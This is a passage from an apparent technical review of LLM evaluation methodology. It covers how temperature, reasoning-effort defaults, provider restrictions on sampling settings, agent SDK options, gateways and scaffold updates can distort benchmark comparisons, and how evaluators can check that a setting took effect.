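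Agents need exactly formatted output to call a tool. *ToolTweak* (2025) reports that in preliminary runs, models at temperatures of 0.7 and above followed instructions less well and wrote badly formed JSON, a data format that many tools require, but it gives no failure rate. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) separates answers that the scoring program cannot read from readable answers that are wrong. Evaluators need this distinction because a more tolerant scoring program can recover some of the unreadable answers, making the same temperature look less harmful.

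### Two agents at five temperatures

Most of these experiments tested single answers, but Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature for agents in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested two open models, called Model E and Model F in the report, on 40 difficult computer-security tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They ran ten attempts per task at temperatures of 0.55, 0.7, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15.

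Model E's success rate declined at temperatures above 0.85, while Model F's hardly changed. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%. The number of different commands it tried rose by 142%, but this variety did not help it find solutions. It did worst on tasks where it kept repeating commands, which used up its time and tokens.

Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F stayed steady because of its other sampling settings. It ran with a top_p of 0.95 and a top_k of 64, which remove unlikely tokens, while Model E ran with a top_p of 1 and no top_k. This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic for the 50-token tool call, but the institutes did not swap the settings between the models, so Model F might have been just as steady without them.

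Repetition also occurs outside greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.7, Model E produced nearly identical successive reasoning steps at some point in 55% of attempts, compared with 4% for Model F.

The exercise also removed the agents' Bash or Python tool while leaving both programs installed. Success rates fell slightly, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect. The agents worked around the missing tool, for instance by running Bash commands from inside Python. However, without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, an increase that success rates alone do not show.

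### Small changes in the average

For strong models at moderate temperatures, the effect on accuracy is often too small to detect. *3DCodeBench* (2026) asked three Gemini 3 models to write programs that build 3D objects, with three seeds at each temperature. Pro and Flash scored about the same at 0, 0.7 and 1.0. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7, and all three did worst at 2.0, the highest value allowed. The number of thinking tokens varied more than the scores. At temperature 0, Flash Lite used about 63,000 per object, far more than at higher temperatures.

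*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for five models on MATH500. Replacing greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.7 changed the measured benefit of step-by-step reasoning by −0.2 points against one baseline (95% interval −1.4 to 1.0) and −0.7 points against another (−1.8 to 0.4). Because the benefit is a difference between two scores, it would not show a shift that affected both equally.

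Average accuracy can also change little while accuracy on single questions changes a lot. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, asked models 21 multiple-choice physics questions, 30 times each, at temperature 0.7. They repeated the test at 1.0, the value Google recommends for Gemini 3. For Gemini 3 Flash, only the temperature changed, and average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 93.2%. This drop is 3.2 standard errors by the formula for a fixed task set, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

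Nearly all of the drop came from two questions, where scores fell by 33 and 40 points. On the question with the 40-point fall, which is about orbital motion, Flash may have switched from one right answer to another rather than become less accurate. The main analysis accepts both answers, giving Flash 100% at 0.7, but the temperature comparison accepts only one, giving it 80% at 0.7 and 40% at 1.0. Without this question, the average drop is 1.0 point, or 1.3 standard errors, which chance could explain.

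The Gemini 3 Pro comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature. Google withdrew the model before the second test, so Tufino and colleagues used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thinking set to medium. Average accuracy rose from 83.8% at temperature 0.7 to 88.4% at 1.0. Accuracy on one question rose from 13% to 100%, which the change of model could fully explain.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models call tools when they need them and use the results. All 19 models in the main comparison ran at temperature 0. As a check, Soni reran QwQ-32B at a higher, unstated temperature. The rate of correct tool use rose from 75.47% to 75.60%, which is one more success in 750 tasks. Answers with runaway repetition fell from 34 to 22 per 1,000, a difference that chance could also produce.

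QwQ-32B was an easy case for this check because it rarely loops even under greedy decoding, so a higher temperature could do little to reduce looping. The result supports using temperature 0 for QwQ-32B on these short tasks, but it does not rule out an effect on the other 18 models.

### When the measure itself depends on temperature

Kingston, Singh and Blair (*Instrumenting Failure*, 2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker, against four opponents. They recorded whether each model's move depended on the information it could see, and how far its stated beliefs about the opponent's hidden state were from a mathematically derived reference. They then repeated the experiment at temperature 0.2 with the same prompts and scoring.

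| Measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, game and opponent where the move never changed with the situation | 16 of 46 | 5 of 50 |
| Share of the model OLMo's decisions in Kuhn poker that ignored the situation | 100% | 0% |
| Memory tests in which memory clearly made play less uniform | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Distance of stated beliefs from the reference, range over three models | 0.250 to 0.288 | 0.252 to 0.298 |

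Changing the temperature left the belief scores stable but changed or reversed the conclusions about moves. In Kuhn poker, OLMo appeared to ignore its cards completely at temperature 0 and never to ignore them at 0.2.

Part of this reversal probably comes from the measure, which counts a model as ignoring the situation only if it makes the same move every time it has the same options. Over thousands of hands at temperature 0.2, a few random departures are enough to break that pattern, even if the model's moves depend no more on its cards than before. Temperature 0, by contrast, hides small changes in the model's preferences that don't alter its top choice. Kingston and colleagues recommend checking a result at a second temperature before treating it as a property of the model. They chose 0.2 after seeing the results at 0, and an earlier version of their prompts had also given very different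 figures for OLMo.

Across these experiments, temperature matters most when a model tends to loop, when long output has to be exact, or when the measure is sensitive to any variation in the output. Moderate changes matter least for models that seldom loop and tasks that tolerate different wordings. Raising the temperature from 0 helped the compressed Qwen3-32B but hurt Phi-4, so the direction of the effect can't be assumed.

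### Unequal temperatures

If temperature can move a score by this much, a researcher who accidentally runs models at different temperatures cannot attribute the difference in their scores to the models. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each on the same security test and meant to use a temperature of 0.3 throughout. The program never sent a temperature to Anthropic's service, so Claude Sonnet 4 ran at the default of 1.0, which Erdem discovered only in a later code audit. If Claude's runs vary more or less than the others, the cause could be the model or the temperature, and 100 runs per model cannot separate the two.

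Service failures distorted the same comparison. Anthropic's overloaded service rejected 91 of 1,135 requests, and the program did not retry them, which cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. An earlier draft counted these failures as refusals by the model. Claude succeeded in the other 61 runs, so its success rate is 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate was 85%, so this choice determines which model ranks higher. The 100% figure may be too high, because longer runs make more requests and are more exposed to an outage, so the uninterrupted runs may have been the easier ones.

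### Four policies for comparing models

Erdem intended to use one common temperature, which removes one visible difference between the models. This works best for closely related systems, such as two versions of one model, or for a product that will keep the same temperature whichever model it uses. However, the same temperature can suit one model and handicap another. With greedy decoding on AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model loops in 37% of its answers and QwQ-32B in 4%, so their ranking partly reflects how often they loop.

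Two inference engines set to the same temperature and top_p can still sample differently, because they may apply the two settings in a different order. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), inference engines apply temperature first by default, but *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* notes that the engine llama.cpp applies top_p first. In the earlier three-token example, with a temperature of 0.2 and a top_p of 0.8, applying temperature first leaves only "search", while applying top_p first also keeps "check" and gives it a 7.6% chance. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, applying top_p first changed accuracy by at most 4 points for the seven models in the main experiment, but one other model gained 12 points on one test.

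Fixing the temperature can also force a change in a more important setting. OpenAI's service does not accept a temperature setting for GPT-5.2 at medium or high reasoning effort, so Tufino and colleagues turned its reasoning off to match the 0.7 they used for Gemini. GPT-5.2 scored 73% with reasoning off and 85% to 86% with it on. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% with reasoning on, so most of the gap between the two models came from turning off GPT-5.2's reasoning to match the temperatures.

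Using each vendor's recommended temperature avoids many of these handicaps and suits claims about what each model can do when people use it as its developer intends. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) says the recommended temperature for reasoning models is usually between 0.6 and 1, partly to prevent loops. But a general recommendation may not suit a particular task. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, did no better on the physics questions at Google's recommended 1.0 than at 0.7. A vendor could also choose a value that does well on popular benchmarks, and some models have no recommended value.

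The provider's default temperature applies when a request doesn't specify one. It is the right choice for measuring what most users of a hosted service get, and the only choice for models that don't let users set the temperature. However, the evaluator may not know the value. The provider can change it between two evaluations, and two companies hosting the same open-weight model can set different defaults. Leaderboard readers may then attribute a difference to the model when it comes from the host.

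A sweep, which tests every model at several temperatures, gives the most information. It shows whether one model leads at every temperature tested or whether the better model depends on the temperature. Its main drawback is the number of runs it needs. Detecting a 2-point gain when the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points takes nine runs per agent, so a sweep of five temperatures would take 45 per agent.

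Reporting only each model's accuracy at its best temperature would also inflate the results, just as publishing the best of several runs does. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the temperature on separate tasks or by publishing the accuracy at every temperature tested.

For a general claim that one model is more capable than another, the vendors' recommended temperatures are usually the best main setting, because they avoid known faults such as looping and don't require changes to other settings. For a claim about a particular product, the evaluator should use the product's own temperature. In both cases, a smaller set of runs at a second temperature can show whether the ranking changes with temperature, using much less computation than a full sweep.

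## Documentation and methods sections: which settings evaluators could set and what they disclosed

An evaluator can follow a temperature policy only if the model's provider accepts the setting and any software in between passes it on. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all withdrawn much of that control from their newest models. Papers still report temperatures, and a reader may need to check the provider's documentation to see whether the model could have used the reported value.

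### Accepted, rejected, ignored or not offered

Suppose an evaluator wants to test every model at temperature 0. The provider may apply the setting, reject the request with an error, or accept the request and ignore the setting. Some software has no option for a temperature at all. According to the vendors' documentation, all four occur among current products:

| What happens to the temperature | Example | What the evaluator sees |
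|---|---|---|
| Accepted and applied | GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off | A normal answer |
| Rejected | Claude Fable 5.2, for some values | An error |
| Accepted but ignored | Gemini 3.6 Flash | A normal answer |
| Not offered | Anthropic's Agent SDK for Python | No such option in the reference |

A setting that the provider accepts but ignores is the most likely to mislead an evaluator, because the model's answer looks just as it would if the setting had been applied. If the provider returns an error instead, the evaluation stops before it produces results, and if the option is missing, the evaluator knows that they didn't choose a value. But when the provider ignores a temperature of 0, that value still appears in the evaluator's code, log and paper. A reader who checks the published code will wrongly take it as confirmation that the model ran at temperature 0.

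If an evaluator runs a model nine times at each of five temperatures on a service that ignores the temperature setting, all 45 runs use the same configuration. The five averages will be similar, so the evaluator may conclude that the model is insensitive to temperature. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, the highest of the five averages will be about 0.6 points above the true accuracy, and the evaluator may recommend that temperature to others as the best.

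### OpenAI and Anthropic

In its developer guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that level, so evaluators cannot choose a temperature for them. Evaluators can choose one for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only by turning off reasoning, as Tufino and colleagues did with GPT-5.2.

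The same rule covers log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each candidate token. With them, an evaluator could see directly how often the leading tokens are nearly tied, and so how much the output could vary by chance. When reasoning is on, the evaluator has to estimate this from repeated answers.

The choice of interface can also determine the reasoning setting. OpenAI offers an older interface, Chat Completions, and a newer one, Responses. Through Chat Completions, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools only with reasoning effort set to "none", while Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra cannot call tools at all. A harness written for Chat Completions can therefore test GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as agents only with reasoning turned off. If a paper named the model but not the interface or the effort level, readers would not know about this limitation.

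Anthropic has restricted sampling settings since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k, and warns that some values return an error. An old evaluation script that always sends temperature 0 may therefore fail on its first request. This does not distort reported accuracy unless the harness catches the error and records a failed task.

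Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that turn thinking off, give thinking a fixed number of tokens or force a tool call, all settings that evaluators have used to hold conditions constant. An evaluator who forces other models to call a tool can't do so with Fable 5.2, so its task also includes recognising that it needs the tool.

### Google's change from advice to ignoring

Google first discouraged changes to the temperature and later stopped applying them. The *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Under that guidance, evaluators could still choose another value.

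Google applied a stricter rule to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* date to July 21, 2026. Google describes temperature, top_p and top_k as "deprecated and ignored" for these two models and has announced that future generations will return an error instead.

A service can ignore one setting in a request and reject the request because of another. *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model's page on Google Cloud's platform for businesses, states that custom temperatures are ignored but that custom frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition, cause errors. An evaluator whose request fails because of a penalty may delete the penalty, see the request succeed, and assume that the service applied all the remaining settings, even though it ignored the temperature.

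For the Gemini 4 models, Google Cloud tells developers to remove the sampling settings but does not say what happens if a request still includes them. In the same instructions, it does say that requests with the old numerical thinking budget or the "minimal" thinking level return an error. Google's earlier announcement suggests that Gemini 4 should also reject requests that set a temperature, but an evaluator would have to test this.

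Google's documentation was inconsistent. The Google Cloud guide recommends removing the settings from all requests to Gemini 3 models, but its tips for better performance still include experimenting with "token sampling parameters". The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sends Gemini 3.5 Flash a temperature of 0, a top_p of 0.95, a top_k of 20 and a seed of 5. A script copied from it would appear to fix every source of randomness. The guide lists top_k as unchangeable for all models after Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, so the top_k setting probably had no effect even before the newer restrictions.

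In the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, users reported that the temperature and top_p controls had disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One replied that both could still be changed through the API, the interface for programs. This doesn't show whether changing them had any effect, because an API can accept a value and ignore it.

### The reasons and the objections

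Google's stated reason is that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". In an earlier guide, Google said that Gemini 3's reasoning works best at the default temperature. The experiments on looping partly support this, since several reasoning models repeated themselves far more often under greedy decoding. The risk of looping at low temperatures justifies a warning, but it does not explain why the service should accept a value without applying it. OpenAI's guide gives no reason for its restriction.

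Google suggests other ways to make output more consistent. One is a system instruction, a standing text that precedes the user's request, with explicit rules for the task. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends using the thinking level or a JSON schema, which fixes the format of the answer. These methods cannot replace a temperature setting in an experiment. A more specific instruction may make one answer more likely, but it changes the prompt and can change which answer is most likely. A schema gives answers the same format but does not make their contents agree.

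An unnamed paying customer raised the fullest set of objections in *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a post on Google's developer forum. The customer argues that researchers cannot replicate a study whose sampling settings are locked and undisclosed, that safety researchers can no longer test how a model behaves across a range of temperatures, and that scores become hard to compare with those of models tested at a specific temperature. The customer proposes at least three to six months' notice of such changes and full control for verified, paying developers.

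The objection about undisclosed settings is sound. If Google changed the sampling inside a model next month, outside evaluators would see only a change in scores. The loss of temperature ranges also prevents them from running a temperature sweep or matching the temperature of an earlier study.

Other parts of the post are weaker. It treats temperature 0 as a guarantee of reproducible code and data extraction, but hosted services did not guarantee reproducible output even when they accepted the setting. It also expects low temperatures to save tokens, but in the 3DCodeBench tests Gemini 3 Flash Lite used far more thinking tokens at temperature 0 than at higher settings. Its comparison with competitors is unreliable because it says GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 give users full control of temperature, although OpenAI had already refused the setting for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on and Anthropic's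 restrictions began with Opus 4.7.

Developers who need to control these settings can still use open-weight models. One user replied to the post that they were moving to the Chinese model GLM 5.2 because it lets users set both temperature and top_p. Evaluators who run such a model on their own server also control the decoder, so they can report the temperature actually used with much more confidence.

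### What an agent SDK leaves out

Evaluators who use an agent SDK have another layer between their code and the model. Anthropic's *Agent SDK reference* for Python lists the options for starting an agent in a class called ClaudeAgentOptions. They include:

- the model, and a fallback model in case the first one fails
- the reasoning effort and the type of thinking
- limits on turns, tokens and estimated cost
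- the system prompt, tools, permissions and sandbox

The SDK has no option for temperature, top_p, top_k or a seed. This holds for every model it runs, including older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose direct interface accepts a temperature. The SDK can forward additional arguments to Claude Code, the underlying program, but these can set a parameter only if Claude Code has a matching option.

Readers can use this to check a methods section. If a paper reports that an agent built with this SDK ran at temperature 0, the researchers cannot have set that value through a listed sampling option. They may have set it another way, such as with a program that rewrites each request before it leaves the machine, but the paper should then describe how. Comparing an agent built with this SDK to one that calls a model directly at temperature 0 would also mix the effects of scaffold and temperature.

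Some options have effects that their names don't suggest. "allowed_tools" lists the tools that the agent may use without asking for permission, but it doesn't prevent the agent from using others. To remove a tool, an evaluator must list it under "disallowed_tools". A paper that presents its list of allowed tools as the agent's complete toolset may therefore misstate which tools the agent could use.

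Settings can also come from outside the evaluator's program. By default, the SDK loads the user, project and local settings stored on the machine, so two colleagues who run identical code may test agents with different instructions. An empty list of setting sources turns this off, but versions up to 0.1.59 treated an empty list as an omitted option, so readers need the version number to tell whether the list took effect. On managed machines, an organisation's policy also overrides the options in the evaluator's code.

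The limits can favour one model over another. The maximum-cost option stops the agent when its estimated spending reaches a set amount. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens and Opus 5.5 costs $20. If output were the only expense, a $2 limit would allow 50,000 tokens per task for Fable 5.2 and 100,000 for Opus 5.5. An equal budget is reasonable for comparing value for money, but it is a poor way to find out which model can solve more tasks.

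### Gateways and substituted models

Many evaluators send their requests through a gateway, such as OpenRouter or Bifrost, which lets them use one format for several providers. The gateway translates each request for the chosen provider and must handle any settings that provider has no equivalent for. For requests to Gemini, Bifrost lists five settings as "silently ignored", including log-probabilities, adjustments to the odds of particular tokens, and whether a model may call several tools at once.

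That switch matters for agents. An evaluator might turn off simultaneous tool calls so that every model takes one action per turn. Bifrost would not pass that setting to Gemini, which could still read five files in one turn while the other models needed five turns. If the benchmark limits the number of turns, Gemini would have an advantage that does not appear in the evaluator's code.

A gateway can also require users to put a setting in a different place. Bifrost's users, for example, have to pass a seed for Gemini among the gateway's "extra" parameters. Even if the seed reaches Gemini, it does not ensure identical answers. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Google Cloud promised only a "best effort" to repeat them.

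The model name an evaluator sets is not always reliable either. In October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluation that ran from September to November could contain results from both models under one name. An opening example for Google's Agent Development Kit, its SDK for building agents, uses the name "gemini-flash-latest", which refers to the newest stable Flash model. A script based on that example may test a different model when someone reruns it.

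Anthropic's services can switch models within a single run if the evaluator enables it. When Fable 5.2's safety filters block a request, an optional feature sends it to Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The Agent SDK's fallback model similarly takes over when the main one fails. Both features keep a product working, but in a benchmark they result in one model getting credit for another's answers. This probably happens most often on security tasks, which the filters are more likely to block.

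### Reasoning effort as a hidden difference

As vendors withdraw the temperature setting, reasoning effort becomes the main control over how a model works, and it creates the same kind of hidden difference. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high. Anthropic warns developers that a request without an effort level still succeeds after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, and that the change "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results".

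An evaluator who sends both models the same request therefore tests them under different conditions. If Fable 5.2 scores 4 points higher, some of that lead may come from its extra thinking. Testing both models at medium and at high effort would separate the effect of extra thinking from the difference between the models.

Defaults differ within a vendor's range as well as between vendors. The table shows the level that applies when a request doesn't specify one.

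| Model | Default reasoning effort |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium |
| Gemini 3 Flash | High |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | High |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | Medium |
| Cybersecurity versions of Carbon and Argon | High |

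An evaluator who switched from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash by changing only the model's name would have lowered the effort from high to medium, making progress between the two generations look smaller than it was. The defaults in the last two rows create a similar problem for security research. Google offers approved organisations a version of Carbon for defensive cybersecurity work, and anyone who compares it with the ordinary Carbon at default settings also compares high effort with medium.

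Setting the effort explicitly removes the accidental difference, but level names aren't equivalent across vendors, so "high" in Gemini and "high" in Claude mean different amounts of work. Google describes its levels as relative allowances for thinking, not guaranteed token counts, and even "minimal" doesn't ensure that thinking is off. For comparisons between vendors, each model's token use and cost per task are more informative than matching labels.

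Software can also change the effort level the evaluator asked for. Anthropic's SDK has five levels, and it falls back from the second highest, "xhigh", to "high" on models that don't support "xhigh". A results table headed "xhigh" could therefore mix two levels. OpenAI lets a program change the effort mid-conversation, so a scaffold that uses more for difficult steps and less for routine ones has no single level to report. If the agent starts subagents to do part of the work, each can have its own model and effort level. Anthropic observed that Fable 5.2, at its highest effort levels, started subagents to review its work, which Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks.

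Anthropic counts thinking towards the limit on output length, so the effort setting affects how much room is left for the answer. Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", so a low limit leaves it enough room. In Anthropic's tests, such an instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, so with the same prompt and limit it can use up its tokens before it writes any text. A harness would score the empty answer as wrong, and the newer model would appear less able because of a limit set for the older one.

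### What methods sections disclose

A reported temperature can mean the value the researchers intended, the value their program sent or the value the provider applied. Most methods sections give one number without specifying which. In Erdem's security tests, he intended to run Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.3, but his program sent no temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Without his code audit, the paper would have mistakenly reported the same temperature, 0.3, for all models.

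Such errors are hard to find from outside. Claude's results at 1.0 were plausible, and no request failed because of the missing value. A reader with the code could have found the mistake, but only by tracing each provider's request separately, because the program handled the other models correctly.

Soni's ToolFailBench assumes that its runs are deterministic at temperature 0, which is easy to test by rerunning the tasks. If 2% of results switch between right and wrong, about the rate in the greedy GSM8K reruns, a single rerun of 100 tasks has an 87% chance of showing at least one switch. The methods section can then report the measured rate.

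The unreported temperature in ToolFailBench's second test of QwQ-32B also matters. The nearly unchanged score is reassuring if the temperature was 1.0, but shows very little if it was 0.1.

Disclosure is most useful when it lets readers find an explanation that the researchers did not test. If Seah and colleagues had reported only their two agents' temperatures, without top_p and top_k, Model F's steadiness would have looked like a property of the model.

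A correctly disclosed setting can later become impossible to reproduce. EvoLink, which resells access to models, tells its customers that custom temperatures have no effect on any Gemini 3 model. The 40-point fall on one of Tufino and colleagues' physics questions suggests that they once did affect Gemini 3 Flash. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, even on the most extreme of 21 questions. Either Google later stopped applying the setting, or EvoLink's statement covers only its own service, or the model changed between the tests. A methods section that gives the run dates and the service used at least lets readers consider these possibilities.

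### Checking that a setting took effect

The simplest check is to record the request that leaves the evaluator's machine and compare it with the intended configuration. This would have revealed Erdem's missing temperature setting on the first day. The evaluator has to record the request at the last point they control, because each layer of software can drop or add settings. With Anthropic's Agent SDK, logging the options in the Python program is not enough, since Claude Code runs as a separate process and sends the requests itself. The evaluator can route these requests through a logging program by changing the address Claude Code sends them to.

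The response is also worth examining because it may include the name of the model that answered, which can reveal a substitution, and it usually includes the number of tokens used. If the request goes through a gateway, the evaluator's log shows only what was sent to the gateway, and only the gateway's own records can show what it forwarded.

The evaluator has to look at the answers to check whether the provider applied a setting, because a log shows only that the program sent it. Temperature can be checked with a prompt that has many acceptable short answers, such as a request for the name of any animal. The evaluator sends the prompt 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at the highest permitted value, alternating between the two so that a busy period on the server affects both equally.

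A useful measure is the share of pairs of answers that match. If the possible answers have probabilities q_1, q_2 and so on, two independent answers match with probability

match rate = q_1² + q_2² + q_3² + …

In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2% at temperature 1. Two answers drawn from these match 42% of the time. The match rate is 36% at temperature 2, 86% at 0.2 and close to 100% under greedy decoding. If the match rate is about 40% at both of the evaluator's settings, the service is almost certainly ignoring the temperature.

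A high match rate at both settings is harder to interpret. The provider may be ignoring the setting, or one answer may be so probable that the temperature hardly matters. A reasoning model may also produce different reasoning each time and still answer "elephant". The evaluator can try a prompt with more varied answers, or run the same test on an open-weight model whose server is known to apply temperature. If that model's answers don't change either, the problem is in the prompt or the evaluator's code.

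Evaluators cannot reliably test whether a service uses the temperature setting by sending an impossible value, such as 50. According to EvoLink's documentation for the Gemini 3 models, the interface returns an error for values outside the valid range but ignores values within it. The error therefore shows only that the service reads the setting.

An evaluator can check whether a reasoning-effort setting took effect by counting thinking tokens, which is a better measure than the variety of answers. They can run a few difficult tasks several times at the lowest and highest levels and compare the average token counts. If "xhigh" and "high" use about the same number of tokens, the software may have replaced one with the other, or the tasks may have been too easy to need more thought.

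These checks take a few hundred short requests, far fewer than one run of an agent benchmark. Repeating them at the end would also reveal a change in the service during the evaluation.

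## Comparisons across versions: tools, agent SDKs and test environments

Even if the model, temperature and reasoning effort stay the same, a software update can change the agent under test. The scaffold sends the model each tool's name, a description and the format of the arguments as text, so rewriting a description changes the prompt. Changes to a tool's output or error messages also change the model's input.

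Small details of a tool can decide whether an attempt succeeds. For example, a test command might print 3,000 lines, with the cause of the failure in the last ten. If the tool passes only the first 1,000 lines to the model, it leaves out the cause, but an update that passes the last 1,000 instead would include it. An error message that lists similar file names can save an agent several searches. If a project's tests take 150 seconds, an agent can check its repair under a time limit of 180 seconds but not under one of 120.

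SWE-bench compares models using mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives them only a command line. Version 1 of the scaffold extracted commands from the model's written answer, while version 2 uses the provider's tool-calling interface. Version 1 also set the temperature to 0 for models that accepted it, and version 2 leaves it unset. SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable. If a new model scores higher on version 2 than an old one did on version 1, the cause could be the model, the command format or the temperature.

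### What an SDK update changes

Upgrading Anthropic's Agent SDK usually also upgrades Claude Code, the program that runs the agent. According to the Python SDK's *Changelog*, the package has included Claude Code since version 0.1.8. Version 0.1.9 contained Claude Code 2.0.49, and version 0.1.18 contained 2.0.72. The notes for some releases list only the new Claude Code version, so an evaluator has to look elsewhere for changes to the prompts or tools. The SDK version alone may not identify the agent, because users can run a separately installed copy of Claude Code instead.

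An evaluation script can behave differently after an upgrade even if nobody edits it:

| Python SDK version | Change | Effect on an unchanged script |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.6 | Fixed a bug that applied a default system prompt when the user gave none | The agent loses instructions it had before |
| 0.1.8 | Included Claude Code in the package | The agent may run a different Claude Code version from the one installed on the machine |
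| After 0.1.59 | An empty list of setting sources takes effect | The agent stops loading local settings and instruction files |

The default for these local files is also easy to misread. According to the notes for version 0.1.0, the SDK would no longer load them automatically, but according to Anthropic's current reference, it loads them by default.

Updates also change how the agent handles service failures. Claude Code has an optional mode for unattended runs that keeps retrying when the service is short of capacity. Since version 2.1.199, this mode has also raised the default limit for other temporary errors from 10 retries to 300. When the service is unstable, an older version might give up on a task that a newer one completes.

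### Updates during an evaluation

A short-lived change to a scaffold can affect scores. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made Claude Code and the Agent SDK perform worse. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 and was reversed on April 7. Another, a bug introduced on March 26, discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which would affect few benchmark attempts.

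On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later tested individual lines of the prompt on a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The 3% figure comes from one of several evaluations and has no error bars, so the typical effect may have been smaller. None of the three changes affected developers who called the models directly.

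An evaluation can easily overlap with such a change. *SWE-Chain* (2026), which tests agents on successive upgrades of software packages, ran its experiments from April 17 to May 5 with Claude Code versions 2.1.113 to 2.1.126. Anthropic fixed the problem in version 2.1.116, so the earliest Claude attempts may have run with the harmful instruction and later ones without it. All three Claude models in the study were among those affected. If one model finished before April 20 and another started afterwards, any difference between their scores could partly reflect the change of prompt.

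An evaluator can cause the same problem by not fixing the version. In *TensorBench* (2026), each task's container, an isolated environment with its own software, installed the latest agent program during several initial trials, so the version changed over the days of the evaluation. The paper discloses the range of versions and the dates, but readers can't tell from the range which tasks ran on which version.

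### Separating the model from the tools

Suppose a company replaces both its model and its tools, and its benchmark score rises from 60% to 66%. These invented figures don't show how much of the gain comes from the new model. To find out, the company also has to test each model with the other set of tools:

| | Old tools | New tools | Gain from new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
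| New model | 61% | 66% | 5 points |
| Gain from new model | 1 point | 2 points | |

The new tools add 4 points with the old model and 5 with the new one, an average of 4.5. The new model adds 1 point with the old tools and 2 with the new ones, an average of 1.5. The new tools therefore account for about three quarters of the 6-point gain. If the company credited the whole gain to the model, it would overstate the model's contribution fourfold.

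The separate gains of 4 points for the tools and 1 point for the model add up to only 5. The remaining point is the interaction, the extra gain from using the new model and new tools together:

interaction = (66 − 61) − (64 − 60) = 1 point

The new model might, for instance, make better use of a search tool that the old model often ignored. Neither component alone produces this extra point, and the averages of 4.5 and 1.5 split it equally between them. Papers may scale the interaction differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as a combination's average score minus the score predicted from the overall average and the separate effects of model and scaffold. In this example, that definition gives 0.25 points for the new model with the new tools, a quarter of the contrast above.

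Each of the four scores also varies by chance. With n runs per combination and a run-to-run standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√n for either average gain and 2s/√n for the interaction. If s is 1.5 points, one run per combination gives an average gain of 4.5 ± 1.5 points from the tools, an average gain of 1.5 ± 1.5 from the model, and an interaction of 1 ± 3. That would be evidence of a gain from the tools, but the gain from the model would remain uncertain.

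Detecting the 1.5-point model effect with 80% power takes eight runs per combination, or 32 in total. Detecting a gap of the same size between two models with one fixed set of tools also takes 32 runs, so the two-by-two design measures the tools effect without extra runs. Interactions are much harder to detect. A 1-point interaction would take 71 runs per combination, so most evaluations can detect only large interactions.

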